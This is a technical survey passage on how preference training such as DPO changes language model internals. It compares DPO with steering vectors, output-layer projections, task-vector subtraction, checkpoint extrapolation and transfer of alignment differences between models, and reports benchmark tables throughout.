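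## What does preference training learn that a fixed edit leaves out?

DPO hardly moves a model's weights, so comparing them before and after training reveals little about what a closed-form edit would have to reproduce. Researchers have therefore measured what the trained network does differently while it generates text. They usually study the neurons of an MLP block. Each neuron has a stored pattern kᵢ, a coefficient aᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. A projection edit rewrites the value vectors, while DPO can also change the coefficients, which depend on the text the model is reading.

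### Which neurons does DPO change?

In 2024, Lee and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how DPO works, proposing that it suppresses a few toxic neurons. They found value vectors in GPT-2 medium that promote insults and compared them before and after training. The vectors were almost unchanged, but their average coefficients had dropped. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small weight changes had together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate these neurons, so that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors rather than removing them. They could undo the training by reactivating the vectors.

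Yang and colleagues tested whether this explains the whole effect in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used activation patching, running each original model with the coefficients of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO. If a few toxic neurons were responsible, patching them alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors align most closely with the toxicity direction achieved 24% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2 medium, 17% on Mistral, 3% on Llama and 2.5% on Gemma.

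Those neurons still matter far more than most. In GPT-2 medium they make up about 0.26% of all neurons, but their share of DPO's effect is roughly 90 times that. In Llama, their share of the effect is more than 50 times their share of the neurons. There are still too few of them to account for most of what DPO does, so the 2024 account seems right about the toxic neurons but incomplete.

The rest is spread across the network. After DPO, every value vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its earlier version, and most neurons' coefficients shifted by an average of between 0.7% (in Llama) and 17% (in Mistral). Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction than before, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues interpret this as DPO balancing opposing effects. The split is weak evidence for that, because a weight change unrelated to toxicity would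 also move about half the neurons each way.

Patching is better evidence. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, GPT-2 medium's toxicity score was 0.139, compared with 0.210 after DPO, and Mistral's was 0.138, compared with 0.191. Llama and Gemma came close to their DPO scores. It is not surprising that patching can do better than DPO, since the patch leaves out every neuron that moved toward toxicity.

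### An edit that changes each neuron by 1%

Yang and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates this pattern without a DPO run. It needs only a toxicity direction u, which they fitted to labelled comments. A neuron's contribution along u is aᵢ(vᵢ · u). The rule shrinks the coefficient aᵢ by 1% if this contribution is positive and enlarges it by 1% if it is negative, so the total falls in both cases.

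Such small changes can have a large effect because the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 520 and the negative ones to −480, for a total of 40. If the edit shrinks each positive contribution by 1% and enlarges each negative one by 1%, the sums become 514.8 and −484.8, and the total falls by 25%, to 30.

The table shows the results when Yang and colleagues applied the rule to the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the direction or its opposite. F1 measures how many words a model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real continuations.

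| Model | Toxicity: unedited | DPO | Edit | F1: unedited | DPO | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |

The edit matched or beat DPO on toxicity for all four models, but it lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO changed F1 by no more than 2%. The edit does better on perplexity. On Llama, for example, log-perplexity went from 1.94 to 1.96 with the edit and to 2.69 with DPO. But perplexity may not be sensitive enough to detect the damage, because on GPT-2 medium log-perplexity stayed at 3.08 for every version of the edit that Yang and colleagues report, even though F1 fell in all of them.

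The edit also depends partly on DPO. Yang and colleagues picked the 55% setting because it gave the best trade-off, and it is close to the share of neurons they had seen move away from toxicity in the DPO models. They also tried a version that needs no labelled comments, in which u is the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words. At the same setting, that version removed less toxicity than DPO on every model.

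Yang and colleagues apply the rule at run time, but it can also be made into a closed-form weight edit. Multiplying a neuron's coefficient by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its value vector by 0.99, so someone could decide once, from average activations, which neurons to shrink and which to enlarge, and store the result in the output matrix W. The rule always pushes towards less toxicity, unlike a projection, which removes a component regardless of its sign.

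For toxicity, a single-direction formula can do about as much as a DPO run, which is good evidence for substitution. But the same measurements count against weight-level substitution and make general substitution less likely. DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged and changes their coefficients, mostly by changing each block's input. This change can vary by text, so a model could still quote an insult where that is appropriate. A rule that changes the same neurons by 1% on every prompt is much less able to make such exceptions, and its lower F1 suggests that it alters ordinary text in ways that DPO does not. The effect is also spread across many neurons, which explains why editing only a few does so little, as Duan and colleagues found when they deleted value vectors.

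The rule also depends on toxicity being represented by a single direction. Yang and colleagues could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups when they used three directions for GPT-2 medium, because most value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another.

### When does a weight change equal a steering vector?

A trained model's weights are just as fixed as an edited model's. The effect of a weight change on the residual stream can vary with the prompt, and how much it can vary depends on the kind of change.

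We can compare three cases for an MLP block that outputs Wa, where a is the list of coefficients for the current token.

- A steering vector s adds the same s to the output for every token.
- A projection edit adds −u(u · Wa). The direction is always u, but the amount depends on a.
- A general change ΔW to the output matrix adds ΔW a, which can vary in both direction and amount.

The projection edit has exactly the same effect as removing u from the block's output at run time. A steering vector is harder to store in W. The natural attempt is ΔW = scᵀ for some fixed vector c, which adds (c · a)s. This equals s for every token only if c · a is always 1. For example, c = (1, 0) works for the coefficient lists (1, 2) and (1, 5), but no c works for (1, 2) and (2, 4), because the second list is twice the first and would receive twice the shift. A bias, a constant that a block adds to its output,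 would solve the problem, but Llama's MLP blocks do not have one.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out how the two are related in general when the changes are small. Fine-tuning a gated MLP block changes its output in two ways. It changes the coefficients that W multiplies, and it changes W itself, which adds ΔW a. Shifting the vector that enters the block can imitate the first effect but has no term for the second. Shifting the block's output can cover both if the shift may depend on the input, but it still misses changes to attention. In a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, the MLP output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of the vector leaving each layer. Adila and colleagues therefore apply their shift at the end of the layer, after the MLP output has joined the residual stream.

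The equivalence fails for larger or more selective changes. Let x be the vector entering a block and F(x) the block's coefficients, so that the block outputs x + WF(x). Changing only W alters the second term but not x, whereas a linear shift after the block multiplies the whole sum by a matrix and so changes both terms.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs and weights are single numbers, with W = 1 and F(x) equal to x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The original block computes x + F(x), which turns −1 into −1 and 2 into 4. The new behaviour should turn −1 into −3 and still turn 2 into 4. Changing W can't do this, because F(−1) = 0 and W therefore has no effect on that input. Multiplying the output by 3 fixes the negative input but turns 4 into 12. Together, the two changes can produce 3x − F(x), which gives −3 and 4.

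Adila and colleagues prove this separation with F held fixed. That assumption fits a closed-form edit of W alone, but real fine-tuning, including DPO, can also change the patterns that determine F, so it is more flexible than the proof allows.

Adila and colleagues found that combining weight updates with activation shifts helped only a little. They trained the two together and constrained them to different directions, because otherwise both learned much the same thing. The combination was best or joint best in five of nine pairings of model and task, and never led by more than 0.6 points.

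Adila and colleagues trained both fixed vectors and input-dependent adapters on six question-answering and reasoning tasks. The adapters are small modules that read the current vector and compute a shift from it. Across four models, their average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, while the fixed vectors were 1.7 to 4.7 points below it. A much smaller adapter, with nearly as few trained parameters as the fixed vectors, beat them on three of the four models. Both methods used gradient training on supervised tasks, so neither is a closed-form edit, but the comparison suggests that a fixed shift can come fairly close to full fine-tuning in accuracy when the task is narrow.

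### One vector for a broad preference data set

Broad preference data are a harder test. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback, a large and varied set of paired answers to general requests, and measured results with the SimPO loss. SimPO, a method related to DPO, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, requires the preferred one to lead by a set amount, and uses no reference model.

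One study built a fixed steering vector for Gemma-2-2B by averaging the difference in layer-12 activations between preferred and rejected answers over 1,000 pairs, then added the vector at every token. One version used the residual stream directly, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The study also trained an adapter that selects, token by token, which of these features to raise or lower.

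| Method | SimPO loss | Share of full training's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.99 | 0% |
| Fixed vector, residual stream | 5.64 | 28% |
| Fixed vector, sparse features | 5.39 | 33% |
| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 | 92% |
| Full SimPO training | 2.19 | 100% |

The best fixed vector achieved a third of the improvement and the adapter nearly all of it. The vector's result is weaker than that fraction suggests. With the settings that Ferrao and colleagues used, a model that gave both answers in every pair the same average log-probability would have a loss of about 5.01, and the best vector's loss was still higher than that.

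Ferrao and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited capacity of any universal vector. That is plausible, but their adapter both depends on the input and is trained with gradients, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A fixed vector trained on the same loss might do considerably better than an average of differences. Ferrao and colleagues did not test one, but the experiments by Adila and colleagues give some reason to expect an improvement.

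A separate test supports the view that a single direction is of little use here. Ferrao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using their internal vectors. It was right 54.75% of the time at the best layer, barely better than guessing and far below the 94% for toxicity in GPT-2 medium. The preference test was somewhat unfair because the classifier had to judge each answer alone. Subtracting the vectors of the two answers to a prompt would have removed much of the variation in topic.

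Much of what the adapter learned and the fixed vectors missed was formatting. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to label the features, then disabled groups of them in the trained adapter. Disabling the features for style, such as punctuation, lists and document structure, raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling those for subjects such as honesty, ethics and safety raised it only to 2.63. The right formatting differs between a poem, a proof and a piece of code, so it makes sense that one vector for all of them would do badly. The labels agreed only moderately with a human's, but the difference in loss is too large for labelling errors to explain easily.

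A model can have a low preference loss and still perform badly. With the adapter, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 53% to 7%, and full SimPO training reduced it to 4%. In a test of open-ended answers, the adapter cut the model's win rate from 8.5% to 1.0%, and the win rate of a larger Gemma model fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a tool for studying preference training, and its results are too poor for it to serve as a replacement. They report only the loss for the fixed vectors, so the vectors may have produced better text than the adapter did. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed vector fits varied preferences poorly, but not that it makes a worse assistant.

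### A steering vector that outscored DPO

The strongest evidence in favour of fixed vectors comes from mathematics and programming. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduces PALRS, which computes a steering vector from just 100 preference pairs. It averages the model's internal vectors for the preferred answers and for the rejected ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes.

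The tests covered five instruction-tuned models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table shows the fraction of problems solved with a vector built for the matching subject.

| Model | GSM8K: unmodified | PALRS | HumanEval: unmodified | PALRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
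| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

La Cava and Tagarelli also trained each model with DPO and SimPO, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and took the best score across these sizes. On GSM8K, PALRS beat both methods on four models, by 2% to 29%, and tied with SimPO on the smallest Llama. On HumanEval, PALRS beat SimPO, the stronger baseline, on four models and tied with it on one. For Llama 8B on mathematics, computing the vector took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

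The DPO baseline was very weak, though. With 100 pairs, three passes and batches of 32, a run makes about 10 weight updates. The run with 1,000 pairs makes about 16, and the run with 10,000 makes about 40. In that last run, the learning rate is still warming up for the first 20 updates. The LLM-jp-4 run had about 30 times as many updates. So PALRS beat DPO runs that had barely trained, and the result is little evidence of how it would compare with a normal one.

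The two methods also had different amounts of tuning. La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to choose the random sample of 100 pairs, the token position, the layer and the strength for each model and subject, but they used only one DPO recipe at each data size. The best of many vectors will look better than a typical one, especially if the search used the benchmark scores. Strength also matters a lot. Every model showed signs of oversteering at the highest setting, and Mistral and the smallest Llama began to show them at about half that strength.

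It is also unclear whether the vectors capture the preferences in the data. On OLMo, the vector built from programming pairs raised the mathematics score to 0.78, slightly more than the mathematics vector did. Perhaps both vectors trigger some general behavior, such as writing out each step. All five models would already have learned such behavior in instruction training.

PALRS adds the same vector at every position at run time without changing the weights, so a developer could store the vector as a bias at the chosen layer. La Cava and Tagarelli considered deleting the direction instead, as a projection would. They decided against it because preferred and rejected answers in their data often differ by only a few important tokens, and they expected deletion to disrupt the model.

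### A correction at the output layer

An intervention does not need training to depend on the prompt. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, apply a kind of projection to the last step of the model, where the unembedding matrix U turns the final internal vector h into a score for every token. The correction uses a few directions, the columns of a matrix V, and a strength α:

new scores = U(I − αVVᵀ)h

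Setting α = 1 removes the chosen directions from h. A value between 0 and 1 weakens them, and a value above 1 reverses them. V and α stay the same for every prompt, but the correction −αUV(Vᵀh) changes with h.

HeadEdit gets its directions from an SVD of the differences between bad and good answers, after subtracting the average difference. The directions therefore reflect how the differences vary between pairs, whereas a steering vector uses the average that HeadEdit removes. Suppose two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). A steering vector would use their average, (4, 0). HeadEdit subtracts that average, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it selects the vertical direction.

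He and colleagues tested three decisions in which the right choice depends on the request: whether to call an external tool or answer directly, whether to refuse or help, and whether to keep a correct answer when the user insists on a false one. They trained LoRA versions of DPO on the same pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For tools and refusals, it counts errors in both directions, so a model can't score well simply by never refusing.

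| Task | Model | Unedited | HeadEdit | DPO | DPO and HeadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| Tool use | Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Tool use | Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| Refusal | Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| Refusal | Gemma-3-4B | 65.7 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Refusal | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 85.7 |
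| False claims | Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| False claims | Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| False claims | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

HeadEdit improved on the unedited model in all nine cases and beat DPO in five. It also beat a fixed steering vector, computed from the average difference, in eight. Neither HeadEdit nor the steering vector uses gradient training, so this comparison gives some independent support to the idea that input dependence helps, although the two methods also act at different layers.

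HeadEdit beat DPO in all three comparisons on tool use and lost all three on false claims. The decision to call a tool appears in the first few tokens, where correcting the token scores can change it. To resist a false claim, the model has to produce the right fact, and changes in earlier layers may help more with that. This explanation is only a guess from nine results, and in two of DPO's losses, DPO training had made the model worse than it was before. On refusals, for instance, DPO raised Llama's rate of complying with unsafe requests from 31.8% to 58.5%.

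HeadEdit distinguishes between requests that need a tool call and requests that don't, but its selectivity has limits too. Adding it to the DPO version of Qwen reduced unnecessary tool calls from 92.8% to 43.1%, but also reduced the share of necessary calls that the model made from 99.6% to 73.8%.

He and colleagues compared how HeadEdit and DPO change the token scores in Qwen and Gemma. The two methods' changes had cosine similarities of only 0.19 and 0.29, and the token changes that HeadEdit can produce covered 7% and 12% of DPO's total squared change. Yet the few numbers in Vᵀh, measured in the original model, predicted 57% and 43% of the variation in DPO's changes on new prompts. So the original model contains much of the information about when DPO will change an answer, and by how much, but HeadEdit's formula uses that information to make a different change. Fitting the map from Vᵀh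 to token scores directly might work better, but it would require some examples of the desired scores.

HeadEdit can be written as a weight edit, since U(I − αVVᵀ) is itself a matrix. He and colleagues instead apply it at run time, and only at selected positions near the start of the answer. Storing the edited matrix in the weights would apply the edit to every token, which they did not test.

### Filtering the gradients and filtering the activations

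The difference between weights and activations also matters during training. In Nadaf's experiment on harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning, removing a subspace from the weight gradients made no difference to the rate of harmful answers (26.6% against 26.7%). Removing the subspace from the residual stream on every forward pass of training cut the rate from 27.7% to 0.0%.

Nadaf found the subspace before any fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described them as careful. The difference between the internal vectors therefore reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. Removing a random subspace of the same size at the same layers did not prevent the harmful answers. Adding the reckless direction to the original model produced harmful answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

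The two filters use the same subspace, but a gradient filter only restricts how the weights may change. The model can still use directions that its weights already write. If a value vector already points along the reckless direction, training can leave that vector alone and raise its coefficient by changing the patterns in the block or by changing earlier layers. The residual stream then contains more of the direction, even though no value vector has moved towards it. An activation filter removes the direction whichever weights produced it. Nadaf's result doesn't prove that training raised coefficients in this way, but it fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that DPO works mostly through coefficients.

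Both filters act during gradient training, so neither is a closed-form edit of a finished model. The activation filter also had the serious side effect of stopping the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented the harm from spreading simply by blocking most of the learning.

Nadaf also tried three weight edits after fine-tuning, which is closer to how someone would use closed-form edits. All three left the harmful tendency in place. In the clearest case, adding the reckless direction brought back harmful answers at the same dose that triggers them in an unedited model, and about 97% of the signal had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

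## When can the difference between two checkpoints stand in for training?

Computing an edit from activations requires choosing a few directions and layers, which may be the wrong ones. The difference between two checkpoints avoids that choice because gradient training has already found the change. It covers every weight matrix, including the patterns that determine when a neuron is active, so it can include context-dependent changes that a fixed direction leaves out. But it saves training only if someone reverses its sign, scales it up, or applies it to a different model.

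### Subtracting bad behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues call adding, scaling and subtracting task vectors "task arithmetic". To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned it for five epochs to imitate online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They tried scaling the vector by values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 0.5. They then had each model continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify.

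| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on toxic comments. That loss can grow without limit, so nothing stops the training, and here it destroyed the model. Subtraction did much better and also beat fine-tuning on harmless comments, although the second comparison is slightly unfair. The harmless fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 17.2, which is outside the limit that Ilharco and colleagues set for the subtracted vector, so they evidently did not scale that fine-tuning down by the same rule.

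Ilharco and colleagues did not compare subtraction with DPO, and the test was mild. On GPT-2 medium, subtraction lowered the toxic share from 4.3% to 1.8%. This is not comparable with the ProFS results, where the unedited model started at 48%. On about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, they found that subtraction still helped but left a lot of room for improvement.

Later work on a larger model is less encouraging. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain subtraction did not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. Subtraction worked better once whatever the toxic task vector shared with seven unrelated ones had been removed from it. The unrelated vectors came from existing public models fine-tuned on material such as physics books, Roman novels and instruction data.

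### Why subtraction differs from training against a behaviour

In the linearized model, running DPO with every label swapped and subtracting the resulting weight change from the starting weights gives exactly the model that ordinary DPO would have produced. Swapping the labels trains the model to prefer the toxic response. It also changes the sign of every margin, so the loss at a weight change Δθ equals the ordinary DPO loss at −Δθ. Gradient descent therefore follows the mirror image of its usual path, and the subtraction reverses the sign of the final weight change. This has no practical benefit, because the swapped run takes as much compute as the ordinary one.

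Ilharco and colleagues instead trained on toxic comments without pairing them with harmless ones, so the model learned everything the comments have in common. Suppose the gradient for a toxic comment is (2, 3), where the first coordinate tracks toxicity and the second tracks the informal style of online comments. A harmless comment has the gradient (0, 3). DPO would use the difference, (0, 3) − (2, 3) = (−2, 0), which leaves the style unchanged. Subtracting the toxic task vector moves the model along (−2, −3), which suppresses informal writing even more than toxicity. That loss would hardly affect perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The extra step that helped Llama-2-7B is an attempt to remove the second coordinate afterwards.

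The two kinds of training also emphasise different examples. Let p be the probability that a model swears in response to a prompt. A step that trains it to swear raises the score for swearing in proportion to 1 − p, while a step that trains it not to swear, by minimising −log(1 − p), lowers the score in proportion to p. Suppose p is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.1 for another, and training on one doesn't affect the other. Training the model to swear and subtracting the resulting change lowers the score nine times as much on the second prompt, where swearing was already rare, whereas training against swearing lowers it nine times as much on the first, where a reduction is more useful.

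These differences add up over a full run. The pairs that the model takes longest to learn contribute most to a DPO run, as Sasaki and Sato showed for the linearized model, and supervised training tends to behave similarly. Training on toxic text therefore tends to depend most on the examples the model is slowest to imitate, while training against toxic text tends to depend most on those it is slowest to stop producing, which may well be different examples.

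The image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues fit this analysis. The researchers subtracted task vectors to make image classifiers forget a task, and the forgetting was strongest where fine-tuning had brought the largest gains. They warn that subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. This limitation matters because people mostly want to remove behaviours that a model does show. For such cases they suggest running gradient ascent and applying only a fraction of the resulting change, which worked better than subtraction on images.

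### How far does scaling work?

Even a difference that points the right way can go too far. Let J(θ) be some measure of how well a model with weights θ behaves, such as the average rating of its answers. If τ is the task vector and s its scale, the second-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀ is

J(θ₀ + sτ) ≈ J(θ₀) + s(g · τ) + ½s²(τᵀHτ)

where g is the gradient of J at θ₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Doubling s doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order one. For small s the first-order term dominates, and the improvement grows roughly in proportion to the scale. For large s the second-order term takes over, and if it is negative, it eventually cancels the gain.

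Suppose a model has a single weight, and moving it by w improves the score by 10w − 5w². A short training run moves the weight by 0.2. The table shows the effect of scaling that change.

| Scale s | Weight change | Gain predicted from the gradient | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −2 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.75 |
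| 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 25 | −6.25 |

At a scale of 5, the gain is almost three times what the short run achieved. At 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before any training. If a longer run had moved the weight by 0.8, the best scale would be only 1.25, and the whole gain would be gone at 2.5.

The first row shows another problem with subtraction. Reversing τ changes the sign of the first-order term but not the second-order one, so a step in the wrong direction does more damage (2.2) than the opposite step brings benefit (1.8). The gap is small here because the step is small. With a step of 1 in each direction, the damage would be 15 and the benefit 5.

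### Extrapolating from a preference-tuned checkpoint

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, use scaling to shorten DPO. Their method, ExPO, takes a supervised checkpoint θ₀ and a checkpoint θ₁ from later preference training, and continues along the line from one to the other:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Subtracting the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint gives a task vector. Adding α times this vector to the DPO checkpoint is the same as adding it to the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint at scale 1 + α. DPO is a good candidate for this extrapolation because it changes the weights so little. In Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, the change from supervised fine-tuning to DPO was about 28 times smaller than the change from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning.

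Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr's supervised checkpoint with DPO for 10%, 20% and 40% of the usual 478 steps and extrapolated from each result, as well as from the fully trained model. To choose α, they generated answers to 1,000 held-out prompts at different values and kept the value whose answers a reward model scored highest on average. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

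| Share of the full DPO run | Chosen α | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The supervised checkpoint scored 8.7%. Extrapolating from a fifth of the run gave a better model than the full run. As in the example with one weight, longer runs left less room for scaling. When α was far too large, scores fell sharply, and the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

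Extrapolation and a larger learning rate both move the weights further, but extrapolation raised reward more when Zheng and colleagues compared them on the 20% run. Doubling the learning rate raised the average reward on held-out prompts from 4.37 to 5.20, while extrapolation raised it to 6.08.

If the four checkpoints lay on one straight line, extrapolation should take them to the same best point. The win rates after extrapolation range from 16.3% to 21.3%, probably more than chance would explain with 805 instructions, so the direction seems to change during training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer runs learn more of the accidental patterns in the data, such as preferred answers being longer on average (319 tokens against 277). To test this, they repeated the 20% run on the pairs with the largest differences in length. The resulting checkpoint had a higher reward than the ordinary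 one (5.05 against 4.37), but extrapolation raised it only to 5.11, so a checkpoint that scores well is not always a good one to extrapolate from.

Length affects the successful runs too. Extrapolating from the ordinary 20% checkpoint nearly doubled the average answer length, from 294 tokens to 567. The win rate rose by 8 points with the length correction and 14 without it, so a good part of the uncorrected gain probably comes from the judge's bias toward long answers. The reward model that selects α may have the same bias.

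Extrapolation usually magnified side effects too, because the formula multiplies the unwanted parts of a change by the same factor as the wanted parts. DPO had made the partly trained models worse at GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and extrapolation made them worse still.

The method also improved twelve public models that had already finished preference training, but the gains were smaller, at 0.3 to 4.5 points. It failed on Storm-7B, which had gone through three rounds of DPO and collapsed at an α of only 0.1. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised checkpoint usually failed too. Zheng and colleagues attribute both failures to weight changes that were already too large.

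Training in the linearized model may extend the usable range. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained separate DPO differences for helpfulness and verbosity on a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, then kept the helpfulness difference at full strength and scaled the verbosity difference by a factor of up to five. Helpfulness collapsed at some settings with ordinary DPO, but the scores changed smoothly with differences from the linearized model. Some of this stability may be automatic, since a model that runs in linearized form has no second-order term. The linearized training took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5, and the main test used only 100 prompts.

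### Moving an alignment difference to another model

A developer who has aligned one version of a model may want to reuse that work on the next. The obvious edit is to add the difference between the old aligned model and the old base model to the new base model. If the new base has weights θ₀ + δ, the same expansion gives its improvement as

g · τ + ½τᵀHτ + δᵀHτ

The first two terms are the improvement on the old model. The third depends on δ, the gap between the two bases. In the example with one weight, a change of 0.2 gained 1.8 points on the original model. The same change would gain 0.8 points on a base that other training had already moved by 0.5, and would lose 0.6 points on one that had moved by 1.2.

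The models need to have been trained from the same checkpoint, not just share an architecture, and their weights must not have moved too far apart since. Two networks that start from different random weights can store the same pattern in different neurons, so adding their weights entry by entry would mix unrelated parts.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tried this across languages. They continued pretraining Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's English-centred chat model and its base. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers 7.03 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.13 after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples. On translated prompts meant to provoke toxic text, adding the difference lowered the average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.09. For another Chinese model,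 fine-tuning scored higher than adding the difference, at 7.58 compared with 7.07. Both models did best when the two methods were combined.

The order of the steps mattered. When Huang and colleagues started from the chat model and then pretrained it on Chinese, the toxicity score was 0.11, so the later training had probably undone some of the alignment. Adding the difference last avoided this. In principle, a developer could also add the difference to restore safety that later fine-tuning has weakened, provided the fine-tuning has not moved the weights too far. This experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training, however, because Meta's chat model had also gone through supervised training.

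In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) transferred the difference between two Llama 3.0 checkpoints to Llama 3.1. Both versions have 8 billion weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
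|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The edit turned a base model into a capable assistant without training, and the result scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on two tests. But its scores are very close to those of Llama 3.0 Instruct, which anyone with the difference already has, on every test except IFEval. The two base models were almost equally good, so the transfer could add little. Llama 3.1 Instruct was better at mathematics mostly because of its newer fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues added the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base, its MATH score rose from 17.3% to 44.7%. They report that differences from DPO also transfer between model versions.

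To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the differences from the four earlier checkpoints to the last one.

| Source of the difference | GSM8K accuracy of the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Stage 1, step 300,000 | 19.6% |
| Stage 1, step 600,000 | 17.3% |
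| Stage 1, final step | 70.3% |
| Stage 2, step 6,000 | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

The difference from the nearest checkpoint worked slightly better than the model's own, while those from the two most distant checkpoints ruined its performance in mathematics. Lin and colleagues conclude that a difference transfers only if moving in a straight line between the two models causes no large loss of performance. They also conclude that stronger models make better use of transferred differences. The second conclusion is less certain because distance alone could explain the pattern. The two strongest checkpoints were only 6,000 steps apart, while the weaker ones were about 300,000 steps apart. The experiments also used only supervised runs on a single subject. Preference fine-tuning usually produces smaller differences, which might tolerate more distance.

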